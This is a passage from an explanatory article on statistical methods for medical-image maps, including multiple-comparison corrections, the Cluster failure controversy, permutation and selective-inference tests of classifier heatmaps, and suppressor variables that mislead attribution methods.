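Here m₁ and m₂ are the average thicknesses in patients and controls, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in each group, and s is the standard deviation within the groups. Suppose patients average 276 micrometres, controls average 280, and s is 12. The bottom of the fraction is 12 × 0.141 = 1.70, so t = −4/1.70 = −2.36. If the two groups did not really differ at this pixel, about 2% of studies would still produce a t at least this far from zero, so p is 0.02. The test assumes that thickness follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, though this matters less when the groups are large.

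Most software runs the t-test as a special case of the general linear model. *A Connection Between Pattern Classification by Machine Learning and Statistical Inference* (Górriz, Jiménez-Mesa and colleagues, 2021) gives this model as y = Xθ + ε. For one pixel, y lists everyone's thickness, X records which group each person belongs to, θ holds the two fitted group averages, and ε holds each person's difference from their group's average. The t value is the fitted difference between the groups divided by its standard error, as before. This form lets researchers add columns to X, such as age, and so compare the groups after removing a straight-line effect of age.

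Statistical parametric mapping repeats the test at every pixel and displays each t value at that pixel's position. Varol, Sotiras and Davatzikos (2018), in *MIDAS*, describe the usual routine of aligning the images, smoothing them, and then testing each point. Smoothing replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, which reduces noise and hides small alignment errors. Researchers mostly choose the filter's width by rule of thumb. A narrow filter leaves too much noise, while a wide one spreads a real difference into healthy tissue or dilutes it until it disappears. Unlike a forest's importance map, the finished map shows the direction of each difference, since a negative t means the retina is thinner in patients.

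### Ten thousand tests at once

If no pixel differs between the groups, testing 10,000 of them at a threshold of 0.05 gives about 500 false positives. Neighbouring pixels have similar values, so many of the 500 will form patches that look like anatomy. *Evaluating Alternative Correction Methods for Multiple Comparison in Functional Neuroimaging Research* does the same calculation for a brain image of 902,629 voxels and gets around 45,000 false positives. Early studies of brain activity used a stricter threshold of 0.001, but according to *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, this would still produce up to 100 false-positive voxels in a typical experiment.

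**Bonferroni correction** divides 0.05 by the number of tests, here giving a threshold of 0.000005. It controls the familywise error rate, the probability of even one false-positive pixel anywhere on the map. It needs no assumption about neighbouring pixels, but it is stricter than necessary when they are correlated. If the map consisted of 100 blocks of identical pixels, there would be only 100 distinct tests, and a threshold of 0.0005 would be enough. In the example, correction raises the observed difference required at a pixel from 3.3 to about 8 micrometres, so a pixel where patients' retinas really are 4 micrometres thinner would be detected in only about 1% of studies.

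**False-discovery-rate control** tolerates some false positives and limits their expected share among the marked pixels. The usual procedure, from Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the N p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k/N) × 0.05

It then marks the k pixels with the smallest p-values. Suppose 400 of the 10,000 pixels have p-values of 0.002 or less. Chance alone would produce up to 0.002 × 10,000 = 20 of these, which is 5% of 400, so the researcher can mark all 400. A doctor should then expect up to 20 of the marked pixels to be false, and cannot tell which. The original proof assumes independent tests, but *Coordinate Based Meta-Analysis of Functional Neuroimaging Data; False Discovery Control and Diagnostics* points out that neighbouring voxels are not independent. Later proofs cover some kinds of positive correlation. Even so, the 5% is an average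 over many studies, and correlated pixels tend to be false together, so a single map may contain no false pixels or a whole patch of them.

**Cluster-size thresholds** use the correlation between neighbouring pixels. The researcher first keeps every pixel whose p-value is below a lenient limit, the cluster-defining threshold, and then discards any connected group small enough to be expected by chance. As *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging* explains, two neighbours are less likely than one to pass the threshold by chance. This method controls the probability of even one false cluster. A significant cluster is evidence of a difference somewhere inside it, but not at every pixel, so a doctor shouldn't read its outline as the edge of the diseased area.

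How large a cluster has to be to count as significant depends on how smooth the map is. The standard formulas come from random field theory, which treats the map as a smooth random surface. For cluster sizes, the theory assumes that the correlation between two points falls with distance along a bell-shaped curve, and that the map is equally smooth everywhere.

**The permutation test on the largest statistic** avoids these assumptions but takes more computing time. The software shuffles the diagnoses among the 200 people, recalculates the whole map, and records only its largest absolute t value. It repeats this 1,000 times to show how large that value gets when the diagnoses are random. A pixel on the original map is significant if its absolute t value exceeds 95% of the recorded values. This controls the familywise error rate because each pixel is compared with the largest values from whole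 maps. Shuffling the diagnoses leaves the images intact, so the correlations between neighbouring pixels stay the same, whatever they are. Researchers can also use the size of the largest cluster instead of the largest t value.

The test requires that patients' and controls' images be interchangeable if the disease has no effect. They aren't interchangeable if the patients were scanned on a different machine from the controls. Górriz and colleagues also discuss a version that records the smallest p-value in each shuffled map. With 1,000 shuffles no p-value can be much below 0.001, which may make this version miss real differences.

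### False clusters in healthy brains

*Cluster failure* (2016), by Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson, tested these corrections in 3 million analyses of functional MRI scans from healthy people at rest. Their earlier version of the work, *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?* (2015), explains the procedure. They drew people at random, in many analyses as two groups of 10 or 20, and used three standard software packages to analyze the scans as if everyone had been doing a task. Any significant cluster was a false positive, and only 5% of analyses should have produced one.

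Tests of single voxels kept the error rate within 5%, often well below it, but cluster tests based on random field theory and similar formulas did not. With a cluster-defining threshold of 0.01, the error rate reached 60% in the earlier version. A threshold of 0.001 worked much better, though Nichols says in *Errata for Cluster failure* (NISOx blog, 2016) that the rate was still almost always above 5%. A popular rule of thumb, which accepted any cluster of at least 80 cubic millimetres at a threshold of 0.001, gave false positives in 50% to 90% of analyses with all but one of the software tools. The main cause seems to be that the correlation between voxels falls off more slowly with distance than the theory assumes, so chance alone produces larger clusters than expected.

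The permutation test was accurate whenever it compared two groups, such as patients and controls. It sometimes failed when testing whether a single group's activity differed from zero.

Flandin and Friston (2017), in *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, replied that the formulas fail only at low cluster-defining thresholds, where the theory is not meant to hold. They repeated one of the two-group analyses at a threshold of 0.001 and found acceptable error rates. They also objected that the pretend task had the same timing for everyone, so a fluctuation shared by all participants could have produced a real signal. Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017), in *Cluster failure*, a commentary with the same main title, pointed out that the results depend heavily on the voxel size to which the software resamples the images.

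In *Cluster failure revisited*, Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018) tested the objection about timing by giving each person a different random schedule. The error rates were no lower, which largely answers the objection. Flandin and Friston's advice to use a threshold of 0.001 fits the original results fairly well, although it reduces the problem without eliminating it.

The 2016 article also seemed to cast doubt on 40,000 studies, and was later corrected. Nichols roughly estimated that 3,500 papers had used a cluster-defining threshold of 0.01 or looser, and that 13,000 had made no correction for multiple tests. He warned against simply discarding either group, since a strong effect would probably survive a better analysis. Results with p-values just below 5% deserve the most suspicion.

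The problem affects maps of cortical thickness as well as brain activity, according to work by Greve and Fischl that Eklund and colleagues cite. Cortical thickness maps resemble retinal thickness maps in that they give one value for each point on a surface. A traditional cluster method failed on them in some settings, but the permutation test did not.

### Two studies of retinal maps

Jáñez-Escalada and colleagues used such tests for the point-by-point comparison of Alzheimer's patients and controls described earlier. They smoothed each thickness map with a filter one millimetre wide, which left the equivalent of 36 separate patches in the whole scan. They then looked for thinning within a circle 3.5 millimetres across, centred on the fovea. They used random field theory to set a cut-off for each layer that kept the familywise error rate at 5%. The theory's assumptions failed in parts of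 four layers, but a permutation test gave similar results.

The retina as a whole was significantly thinner across the centre of the circle, and this region extended upwards and towards the nose. The nerve fibre layer was thinner above the fovea, the ganglion cell layer on the side nearer the temple, and the inner nuclear layer on both sides and below. The 5% chance of a false region applies separately to each of the eleven maps, one for the whole retina and one for each layer. If the maps were independent and patients and controls did not differ, the chance of at least one false region would be 43%. Six maps showed significant regions, which is hard to explain by false positives alone.

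In *Optical coherence tomography with voxel-based morphometry*, Huang, Pisa and colleagues (2023) compared 131 people with multiple sclerosis, or a first attack suggestive of it, to 50 controls. They used only eyes with no history of optic nerve inflammation and with normal average nerve fibre thickness around the optic nerve. They set the false-discovery rate at 5%, required a small minimum cluster size, and adjusted for age, sex and total retinal thickness.

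After a first attack, the nerve fibre layer was thinner near the optic nerve head. In people with relapsing disease, the thinner region also included areas above and below the fovea, and in progressive disease it filled the space between the nerve head and the fovea. The ganglion cell and inner plexiform layers, measured together, were thinner in a C-shaped area on the nose side of the fovea in all three groups. Standard whole-area measurements found no difference between the first-attack group and the controls. As a check, Huang and colleagues scanned ten healthy people twice and found no pixel that differed significantly between the two sets of scans after correction.

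Both studies map groups, but some retinal scanners produce a deviation map for a single patient, which compares each point with a database of healthy eyes. *Homonymous visual field defect and retinal thinning after occipital stroke* describes one that uses yellow for thicknesses in the lowest 5% of the normal range and red for the lowest 1%. This comes closer to answering the lesion question, but it also involves many tests. If the colours are not corrected for the number of tests, a map of 10,000 pixels from a healthy eye would have 500 coloured pixels on average, 100 of them red.

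### Significant pixels and predictive pixels

A significance map can't show what a classifier relies on. In the invented hospital, the map would stay the same if the developers replaced the network.

A small p-value also doesn't mean that a pixel is useful for diagnosis. For two groups of n people each, the formula for t simplifies to d × √(n/2), where d is the difference between the averages measured in standard deviations. The same difference is therefore more significant in a larger study, even though the two groups overlap just as much. The table shows the expected t value for three sizes of difference, along with the accuracy of the best possible diagnosis from that pixel alone. It assumes that pixel values follow a bell curve in each group and that there are equal numbers of patients and controls.

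| Difference (standard deviations) | People per group | Expected t | Expected t passes Bonferroni for 10,000 pixels | Best accuracy from this pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.7 | No | 52% |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 7.1 | Yes | 52% |
| 0.33 | 100 | 2.4 | No | 57% |
| 0.33 | 1,000 | 7.5 | Yes | 57% |
| 1 | 10 | 2.2 | No | 69% |
| 1 | 100 | 7.1 | Yes | 69% |

Statistical significance depends on sample size. A pixel that distinguishes patients from controls barely better than chance passes the strictest correction for multiple comparisons when each group has 10,000 people, but a far more useful pixel fails it when each group has ten. A blank area on a map from a small study is therefore poor evidence that the area is healthy.

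Huang and colleagues followed patients for about six years after a first attack, during which 25 were diagnosed with multiple sclerosis and 16 were not. At the start, the nerve fibre layer was significantly thinner than in controls among the 25 but not among the 16, and they concluded that this thinning predicted a second attack. But when they compared the two patient groups directly, they found no significant difference. Finding a significant difference from controls in only one group doesn't establish that the groups differ from each other, because a result can easily be significant in 25 people and not in 16 just because the second group is smaller.

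The differences are also small if the aim is to judge a single patient. In the significant area, the nerve fibre layer was on average 4.75 micrometres thinner in the 25 patients than in controls. For most pixels, thickness varied between repeat scans of the same healthy eye with a standard deviation of up to 3 micrometres. Huang and colleagues leave measuring the method's sensitivity and specificity for individual patients to future work.

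Single-pixel tests also miss information that exists only in a combination of pixels, as in the pair of brain regions that Langs and colleagues studied. Varol and colleagues consider this a major limitation.

### Differences that are not the disease

Correcting for multiple tests protects only against false positives that arise by chance. If patients' images differ from controls' for a reason other than disease, the test will correctly detect that difference, and the evidence for it will be stronger in a larger study.

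Alignment errors are one such reason. The retina thickens steeply around the pit of the fovea. If it gains 10 micrometres over a tenth of a millimetre, and patients' scans are all off-centre by that distance in the same direction, the map will show a false difference of 10 micrometres, with apparent thinning on one side of the pit and thickening on the other. Tilt also causes errors, because a slanted beam takes a longer path through the tissue and makes it measure too thick. Jáñez-Escalada and colleagues therefore multiplied each thickness by the cosine of the tilt angle. Without this correction, the 10-degree tilt of one participant's scan would make a retina of 286 micrometres measure about 4 micrometres too thick, when the average difference between patients and controls was only 5.1 micrometres.

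Age is harder to deal with. In Huang and colleagues' study, the people with progressive disease averaged 46.6 years and the controls 34.4. Older people also had a thinner nerve fibre layer on the nasal side of the fovea, where much of the disease-related thinning appeared. Huang and colleagues adjusted for age, but with a twelve-year gap, the result depends heavily on the assumption that thickness declines linearly with age.

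Jáñez-Escalada and colleagues compared their two groups without such an adjustment and described them as matched for age (p = 0.587). But they report mean ages of 79.2 years for patients and 75.7 for controls, with standard deviations of 3.9 and 2.8. A t-test on these figures gives a t of 3.3 and a p-value of about 0.002. Unless the published figures contain a misprint, the patients were significantly older, and some of the thinning on the maps may be due to age.

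## How a classifier's own map is tested against chance

Researchers can test the trained classifier, or a map drawn from it, instead of the raw images. To do this, they work out how often chance alone would produce an equally good result.

### Testing the whole classifier

Given 10,000-pixel images of 100 people, a training program will nearly always find some pattern that fits the diagnoses, even if the disease leaves no trace in the images. Such a pattern usually fails on test images, but if there are only a few, a useless classifier can still label 70% of them correctly by luck. Golland and Fischl (2003), in *Permutation Tests for Classification*, proposed a way to measure how accurate a classifier can be by luck alone.

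Researchers train a classifier on images from some of the people, test it on images from the others, and average the error over many random splits. Then they shuffle the diagnoses among the people and repeat the whole procedure, including the training, thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the average error is at least as low as with the real diagnoses. The null hypothesis is that this type of classifier can't learn to predict the diagnosis from these images. A simple coin-toss calculation can't replace this test because the splits reuse the same people, so their results aren't independent.

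Golland and Fischl tried this on measurements of cortical thickness from 50 people with Alzheimer's disease and 50 controls of similar age. Accuracy levelled off at about 71% once the training set reached 40 people. The p-value fell from 0.17 with 10 test people in each split to 0.05 with 20 and 0.007 with 40, although the accuracy hardly changed. For every combination of training and test size, they used 10,000 shuffles with 1,000 splits each, which meant training ten million classifiers.

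A second experiment needed far fewer images. One person looked at faces and houses in a brain scanner, giving 15 activity maps of each kind. After training on 20 maps, the classifier labelled 93% of the others correctly (p < 0.05), or 100% (p < 0.02) when Golland and Fischl restricted it to the visually active part of the cortex. The face and house maps differ much more than the brains of patients and controls do. A clinician needs to see the accuracy as well as the p-values to recognize this, because the smallest p-value, 0.007, belongs to the classifier with 71% accuracy.

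Passing the test means only that the images in this collection contain something that predicts the label. The classifier in the invented hospital would pass easily because of the corner marker.

The test also gives one p-value for the entire image. In the experiment with faces and houses, Golland and Fischl coloured each point on the cortex by how heavily the classifier weighted it, but they hid the smaller weights only to make the picture readable.

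### A p-value for every pixel's weight

Their classifier was a linear support vector machine, or SVM. It adds a constant to the weighted sum of the pixel values and returns "patient" if the total is positive. If each person is a point in a space with one axis per pixel, the classifier is a flat boundary with patients on one side and controls on the other. When there are more pixels than people, many boundaries separate the two groups perfectly, and training sets the weights to give the one with the widest empty gap around it. The distance from this boundary to the nearest people, called the margin, equals 1/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, so a wide margin goes with small weights. Most software lets a few people fall inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary.

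Researchers can test an SVM's weight at each pixel by shuffling the diagnoses, retraining the SVM and recording the new weights. *Support vector machine-based classification of schizophrenia patients and healthy controls* reports 5,000 such shuffles, using images of the brain's grey matter. The p-value for each voxel (a 3D pixel) was the proportion of its weights from the shuffled data that were at least as large as its real weight.

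Gaonkar and Davatzikos (2013), in *Analytic estimation of statistical significance maps*, showed that a formula can approximate the result more than a thousand times faster. The reasoning is easiest to follow for the least-squares SVM, a variant that Varol and colleagues use. Code each patient as +1 and each control as −1, and call these labels yᵢ. The weight of pixel j is then

wⱼ = Σᵢ Cⱼᵢ yᵢ

where the sum runs over all the people. The coefficients Cⱼᵢ depend on the images but not on the diagnoses, so the software has to compute them only once. Shuffling the diagnoses just changes which coefficients get a plus sign and which a minus. If the two groups are the same size, the shuffled weights average zero and their standard deviation is close to √(Σᵢ Cⱼᵢ²). A sum of many small terms with random signs also follows a bell curve fairly closely, which gives a p-value without any shuffling.

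Suppose a study has 200 people and a pixel's coefficients are all either 0.001 or −0.001. The shuffled weights then have a standard deviation of 0.001 × √200 = 0.014. A real weight of 0.04 is 2.8 standard deviations from zero, so p is about 0.005. A map of these p-values still needs a correction for multiple tests.

Shuffled diagnoses are harder to separate than real ones, so the margin shrinks and the weights grow. If the researcher tests the weights alone, a real weight can therefore look ordinary next to the shuffled ones even though it belongs to a much better classifier. Varol and colleagues describe a later statistic from Gaonkar's group that accounts for the margin by dividing each weight by ‖w‖². Suppose a pixel has a weight of 0.02 in the real SVM, where ‖w‖ is 0.5, and typically also 0.02 in the shuffled ones, where ‖w‖ is 1. The statistic is then 0.08 for the real diagnoses and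 typically 0.02 for the shuffled ones. A bell curve approximates the distribution of this statistic across shuffles too, so the researcher again avoids the retraining.

Varol and colleagues extended the statistic in their MIDAS method, which trains a separate SVM on each of many small, overlapping neighbourhoods and combines the results. Every voxel is in at least 20 neighbourhoods. An older technique, searchlight, assigns the accuracy of each neighbourhood's classifier to the central voxel, so it can mark a voxel that carries no information but has informative neighbours. When Varol and colleagues added artificial shrinkage to scans of healthy brains, MIDAS found the altered areas with higher sensitivity and specificity than standard voxel-by-voxel tests. It also gave more reproducible maps of brain activity in people who were lying or telling the truth, although nobody knows the correct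 map for that task. But a MIDAS map summarizes many small classifiers, so it doesn't explain the decisions of a single classifier that a hospital uses for diagnosis.

A map of SVM weights describes the classifier that produced it, because a linear classifier consists only of its weights and a constant. The p-values are easier to misread. Each one comes from shuffling the diagnoses for the whole image, so the null hypothesis is that the diagnosis has no link to the image at all. Rejecting it at a pixel shows that the weight there is larger than random diagnoses would produce. The pixel may still have no link to the disease, since an SVM can put a large weight on a suppressor. Varol and colleagues therefore combine the weights with the correlations between pixels before drawing a map.

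### Why a network's chosen region looks significant

A neural network has no single weight for each pixel, and the map a clinician sees is usually a heatmap for one patient. The network and the heatmap method select the highlighted region from that patient's image, probably because something there looked unusual. Because the region was not fixed in advance, there is a problem with the obvious test, which is to compare its pixels with the same region in a healthy person's image and calculate a p-value.

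Two images of pure noise show how strong this bias can be. Each has 10,000 pixels with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If a program selects the 100 brightest pixels in the first image, they will average about 2.7, while the same 100 positions in the second image will average about 0. A standard test assumes that the positions were chosen beforehand, in which case the difference between the two averages would have a standard deviation of only 0.14. The observed difference is 19 times that, so the p-value is practically zero even though both images are pure noise. A network selects pixels less crudely, but the bias works in the same direction.

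The usual remedy is to select a hypothesis with one half of the data and test it with the other. Shiraishi, Miwa and colleagues (2023), in *Bounded P-values in Parametric Programming-based Selective Inference*, point out that splitting the data cannot test an individual case, and a doctor has only one scan of the patient to judge. A Bonferroni correction for every region the network could have selected is also unworkable, because an image of 256 pixels has 2²⁵⁶ possible regions, roughly a 1 followed by 77 zeros.

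### Selective inference

*Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region* (Miwa, Duy and Takeuchi, 2023) corrects the bias with selective inference. This technique compares the observed difference only with differences from hypothetical images in which the network would have selected the same region.

The model treats each pixel in the patient's image, and in a reference image from a healthy person, as a true signal plus random noise. The noise follows a bell curve, has the same known standard deviation σ everywhere, and is independent from pixel to pixel. The heatmap comes from class activation mapping (CAM), a forerunner of Grad-CAM, and the highlighted region is all pixels that score above a set threshold.

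Miwa and colleagues test two null hypotheses. Under the "mean null", the average signal in the region is the same in the patient's image and the reference image. Under the "global null", the two images have the same signal at each pixel of the region. For the mean null, the statistic z is the patient's average in the region minus the reference average. If the region had been fixed beforehand and had m pixels, noise alone would give z a standard deviation of σ√(2/m).

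For the correction, the software keeps everything else about the two images as it is and varies only z. It does so by brightening the region in the patient's image and darkening it in the reference by the same amount, or the reverse. At each value of z it works out which region CAM would highlight. Let A be the set of values for which this is exactly the region in the real heatmap. The corrected p-value is

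p = P( |Z| ≥ |z|, given that Z is in A )

where Z is a random difference due to noise alone.

In an invented example, a region has 50 pixels and σ = 1, so the standard deviation of Z is 0.2. The observed difference is 0.6, or three standard deviations, and the naive p-value is 0.003. CAM highlights exactly this region only when the difference exceeds 0.55. Noise produces a difference above 0.55 in 0.30% of cases and one above 0.6 in 0.135%, so the corrected p-value is 0.135/0.30 = 0.45. Among the cases where noise alone leads the network to select this region, almost half would have a difference above 0.6. A difference of 1.2 would still have a corrected p-value below one in a million.

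Software can find A even for a complicated network because most operations in a convolutional network are piecewise linear. As z changes steadily, each score on the heatmap follows connected straight line segments, and the software can calculate exactly where each segment crosses the threshold. Miwa and colleagues built this into Keras, a common library for neural networks, so developers don't have to derive the steps again for every new network design.

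The search takes many passes through the network. Shiraishi and colleagues shorten it by calculating, at any point, the highest and lowest p-values that the unexplored part of the line could still produce. The search can stop once the highest is below 0.05 or the lowest is at least 0.05, because the test's conclusion can no longer change. Fixing additional details of the network's calculation, beyond the region it selected, takes even less computation. This still controls false positives but misses more real differences.

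Miwa and colleagues first tested their method on noise images of four sizes, from 64 to 4,096 pixels, with 1,000 images of each size. The corrected test kept its false-positive rate at 5%, while the naive test exceeded that rate. On 256-pixel images with a real signal in one area, the corrected test detected the signal more often than either a Bonferroni correction or the shortcut that needs less computation.

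They then used brain images, 939 with a tumour and 941 without. In one tumour-free image, CAM highlighted a region with a naive p-value of 0.00, which wrongly indicated that something was there. The corrected p-value was 0.43. In another tumour-free image, correction raised the p-value from 0.00 to 0.78. In an image with a tumour, the corrected p-value was still only about 0.0002. These examples illustrate the correction well, but individual images can't establish how often the method errs on real scans.

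### What the corrected p-value leaves open

The error guarantee depends on the noise model, which fits medical images poorly. Scanner software smooths and resamples images, which gives neighbouring pixels similar noise. If the noise at every pair of pixels in a 50-pixel region had a correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation of the region's average would be 3.3 times what the model assumes, and the p-values would be far too small.

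Normal variation in anatomy may be a bigger problem. In the model, everything except noise is signal, so if a healthy patient has slightly larger ventricles (the fluid-filled spaces in the brain) than the person in the reference image, the null hypothesis is false in that region. The test would be right to reject it, even though the patient has no disease. With a single reference image, it's hard to tell an abnormality from a difference between two healthy people.

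The test also compares image content with a healthy reference, so it can't show that the network relied on the highlighted region. In the invented hospital, a faithful heatmap highlights the corner marker. If the healthy reference has no marker, the difference is real and the corrected p-value is tiny. An unfaithful heatmap over the infected upper right lung would also give a tiny p-value, because infected lung differs from healthy lung, even though the network doesn't use that region. Selective inference therefore comes closer to testing whether a region contains a lesion than whether the network used it, and the reference image limits how well it can test for a lesion.

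### Replacing a region and watching the output

To test whether a network relies on a region, researchers have to change the region and run the network again. Miwa and colleagues describe work by Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2020) that does this. It compares the model's prediction with the prediction one would expect after replacing some features with counterfactuals, or values they might plausibly have had instead.

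Suppose a network gives an X-ray a 90% probability of pneumonia. A second program, trained to fill in missing parts of X-rays, generates 99 plausible versions of the upper right lung, and the network scores each altered image. If the original scores higher than all 99, its rank gives a p-value of 1/100, or 0.01. The null hypothesis is that the real upper right lung affects the output no differently than a plausible substitute would. In the invented hospital, the score would stay at 90% whatever that region looked like, so the test would correctly give no evidence that the network relied on the region.

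The result depends on the program that fills the gap. If the program replaces the corner marker with a blank corner, the pneumonia score drops sharply and the test detects the network's reliance on the marker. But a program that uses the rest of the image might put the marker back, because the enlarged heart is a sign that the patient was lying in bed. The score would then hardly change, and the test would miss the only thing the network uses. Near-identical pixels cause the same problem in a random forest.

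Miwa and colleagues raise a different objection, that selection bias returns if somebody picks the regions by looking at the image. Testing every possible region is impractical, so Burns and colleagues tested only those that a human expert or an object detector had picked out. A fixed list of anatomical regions, drawn up before anyone sees the scan, would avoid this bias, though the regions might not match the shape of a lesion.

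Teneggi and colleagues connected replacement tests to Shapley values. Each change in output that SHAP averages can have its own test. In the earlier example with two lungs, one such change comes from revealing the right lung when the left is already visible. The null hypothesis here is that, with the left lung visible and plausible substitutes everywhere else, the output has the same distribution whether the right lung is real or a substitute. Each set of visible regions has a separate null hypothesis. If one diseased lung is enough to determine the network's output, revealing the right lung might change the output greatly when the left is hidden and not at all when the left is visible.

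### Testing the slices of an amyloid classifier

A study of Alzheimer's disease shows what can go wrong when the groups in a test come from the classifier. In *Deep learning-based amyloid PET positivity classification model in the Alzheimer's disease continuum*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2021) tried to predict whether a person's brain contains deposits of the protein amyloid. The scan that shows amyloid directly is expensive and not available everywhere, so they used a more common scan that measures how much glucose each part of the brain consumes.

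Kim and colleagues' network divides each brain image into 291 slices along three directions. A small network scores each slice, and a final layer combines the scores into one prediction. They trained and validated the full network with data from 1,433 people, then tested it on 100 patients from another hospital. Over 50 training runs, it classified an average of 69% of those patients correctly.

CAM did not suit this design because the final layer mixes the slices and loses the location information. Kim and colleagues instead divided the 100 patients into those the network had classified as positive and those it had classified as negative, and compared the two groups' scores for each slice with a t-test. The scores differed significantly (p < 0.05) for 20 slices in one direction, 27 in the second and 24 in the third. They marked a point wherever three significant slices, one from each direction,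 crossed, which gave 20 × 27 × 24 = 12,960 points. They kept the nine brain regions that contained more than 50 points.

The t-tests are circular because they compare slice scores between groups that the network defined by combining those same scores. Neighbouring slices look alike and tend to have similar scores, so a slice's score can differ strongly between the two groups even if the final layer gives it almost no weight. Grouping patients by their actual amyloid scans would have removed the circularity and shown which slice scores carry information about amyloid. The threshold of 0.05 also did not account for the number of slices, since 291 tests would give about 15 significant slices by chance.

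Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the crossing points add an error. If the network responded to just two spots in the brain, two slices in each direction could be significant. These slices would cross at eight points, six of them meaningless. The requirement of 50 points per region is meant to remove meaningless points, but it favours large regions because they contain more points, whether meaningful or not.

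For comparison, Kim and colleagues tested the raw scans voxel by voxel for differences between patients with and without amyloid. They found seven regions, only one of which, the right superior parietal gyrus near the top of the brain, was also among the nine from the slice scores. The network may have been using information that voxel-by-voxel tests miss, or the slice method may have marked the wrong places. Swapping one slice's score between patients and measuring the change in the final prediction would directly test how much the network relies on that slice, without retraining.

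## What theory and simulated images show about false highlights

A pixel with no link of its own to the disease can still help a classifier subtract noise from another pixel. The classifier may rely heavily on such a pixel, which is called a suppressor. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that many popular attribution methods highlight suppressors, and that people then mistake them for signs of the disease.

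### How a pixel without information gets a large weight

Suppose pneumonia raises the brightness of one lung pixel from 100 to 110, but differences in exposure shift all the pixels in each X-ray by the same amount, anywhere from −20 to +20. A lung reading of 108 could then come from a patient or a healthy person. A shoulder pixel reads 150 plus the exposure shift whether or not the person has pneumonia, so by itself it is useless for diagnosis. But the lung value minus the shoulder value is always −50 in healthy people and −40 in patients, so a classifier that does this subtraction makes no mistakes. Its weights are +1 for the lung and −1 for the shoulder, so a map of the weights' sizes highlights both pixels equally.

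A heatmap for one patient can be even more misleading. Suppose a patient with pneumonia has an X-ray that is underexposed by 5. The lung pixel is 105, the average over equal numbers of patients and controls, and the shoulder pixel is 145, which is 5 below its average. Under Lundberg and Lee's formula for linear models, each pixel contributes its weight times its difference from its average, so the lung contributes 0 and the shoulder contributes +5. The classifier correctly returns "pneumonia", but the heatmap highlights only the shoulder.

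Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, work out a version in which the noise doesn't cancel completely. The diagnosis y is +1 for patients and −1 for controls, and the two features are

x₁ = y + η₁

x₂ = η₂

The noise terms η₁ and η₂ follow bell curves with standard deviations s₁ and s₂, and their correlation is c. Only x₁ carries the diagnosis. The most accurate classifier possible adds up w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and returns "patient" if the total is positive. Its weights are

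w₁ = α and w₂ = −α × c × s₁/s₂

where α just scales the weights so that their squares add up to 1. With noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, c × s₁/s₂ is 1.01, and the weights are 0.70 and −0.71. The uninformative feature looks as important as the informative one. In other settings its weight can be more than twice as large.

Using x₂ improves the classifier's accuracy, even though x₂ alone would do no better than chance. The best classifier labels 87% of people correctly with x₁ alone and 97% with both features.

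In an image, x₁ could be a pixel inside a lesion and x₂ any pixel that shares noise with it. Haufe and colleagues mention lighting as one source of shared noise in photographs. They also give a medical example without images, where a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model needs the patient's age to determine whether a reading is high.

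### The statistical association property

Haufe and colleagues use a condition called the statistical association property to judge attribution methods. A method has this property if it gives importance only to features that are associated with the diagnosis:

feature j gets non-zero importance ⇒ xⱼ and y are not independent

The condition is necessary for a trustworthy highlight but not sufficient. For example, the corner marker in the invented hospital meets it because the marker appears mostly on X-rays of pneumonia patients.

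Several methods commonly used for images violate the property, including LIME, SHAP, plain gradients, integrated gradients (which add up gradients on a path from a blank image to the real one) and layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP (which passes the output back through the network layer by layer). Counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest change that would flip the decision, and partial dependence plots, which show the average output at each value of a feature, violate it too. Shapley values in general may or may not have the property, depending on how the software defines the payout. Grad-CAM isn't on the list, but it may still violate the property.

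The list includes permutation importance, which matters for maps drawn from random forests. In the two-feature example, shuffling x₂ makes the classifier subtract another case's noise from x₁. Its accuracy falls from 97% to 81%, lower than that of a classifier trained on x₁ alone. The suppressor, x₂, therefore gets a permutation importance of 16 percentage points, compared with 47 for x₁.

Pixel flipping, a standard test of faithfulness, fails for the same reason. It removes the highlighted pixels and counts a large drop in performance as evidence that the map is good. Removing a suppressor also lowers performance, so maps that highlight suppressors score well.

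A few methods pass in the two-feature example. The best known is Pattern, which Haufe and others proposed in 2014. It scores each pixel by its covariance with the classifier's output, meaning how much the two vary together across the training images. In the X-ray example, exposure is the only thing that varies in the shoulder pixel, and subtraction has removed exposure from the output, so the covariance is zero and the shoulder stays blank. Wilming and colleagues point out that the successful methods all use the correlations in the training data, which methods based on the model alone ignore.

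### Gini importance and decision trees

Haufe and colleagues' list leaves out Gini importance and selection frequency. *Context-dependent feature analysis with random forests* (2016) reproduces a formula by Louppe and colleagues for Gini importance in an idealized forest, where training data is unlimited, each feature has a few fixed values, and the trees choose features to split on at random. With only two features, the importance of x₂ is half of what it reveals about the diagnosis by itself, plus half of what it adds once x₁ is known. If x₂ is a suppressor, it reveals nothing by itself but adds information once x₁ is known, so its importance is above zero.

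A small example shows how this happens inside a tree. Let the diagnosis y and the exposure x₂ each be 0 or 1, like two separate coin tosses, and let the lung pixel be x₁ = y + x₂. A person with x₁ = 0 is healthy and a person with x₁ = 2 is ill, but half of all people have x₁ = 1 and could be either. If a tree splits three ways on x₁ first, a second split on x₂ fully separates the healthy from the ill in this middle group. The group's Gini impurity falls from 0.5 to 0, and because the group contains half of all people, x₂ scores 0.25. If a tree splits on x₂ first, x₂ scores 0. Averaged over both kinds of tree, the suppressor x₂ scores 0.125 and the lung pixel x₁ scores 0.375.

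The suppressor gets a quarter of the total importance. If every tree in the forest split first on x₁, the more useful first split, the two features would get equal importance scores. A single decision tree has the same problem, although many people consider small trees readable without an explanation tool. A doctor who followed the branches would find that the last test before the diagnosis is on exposure.

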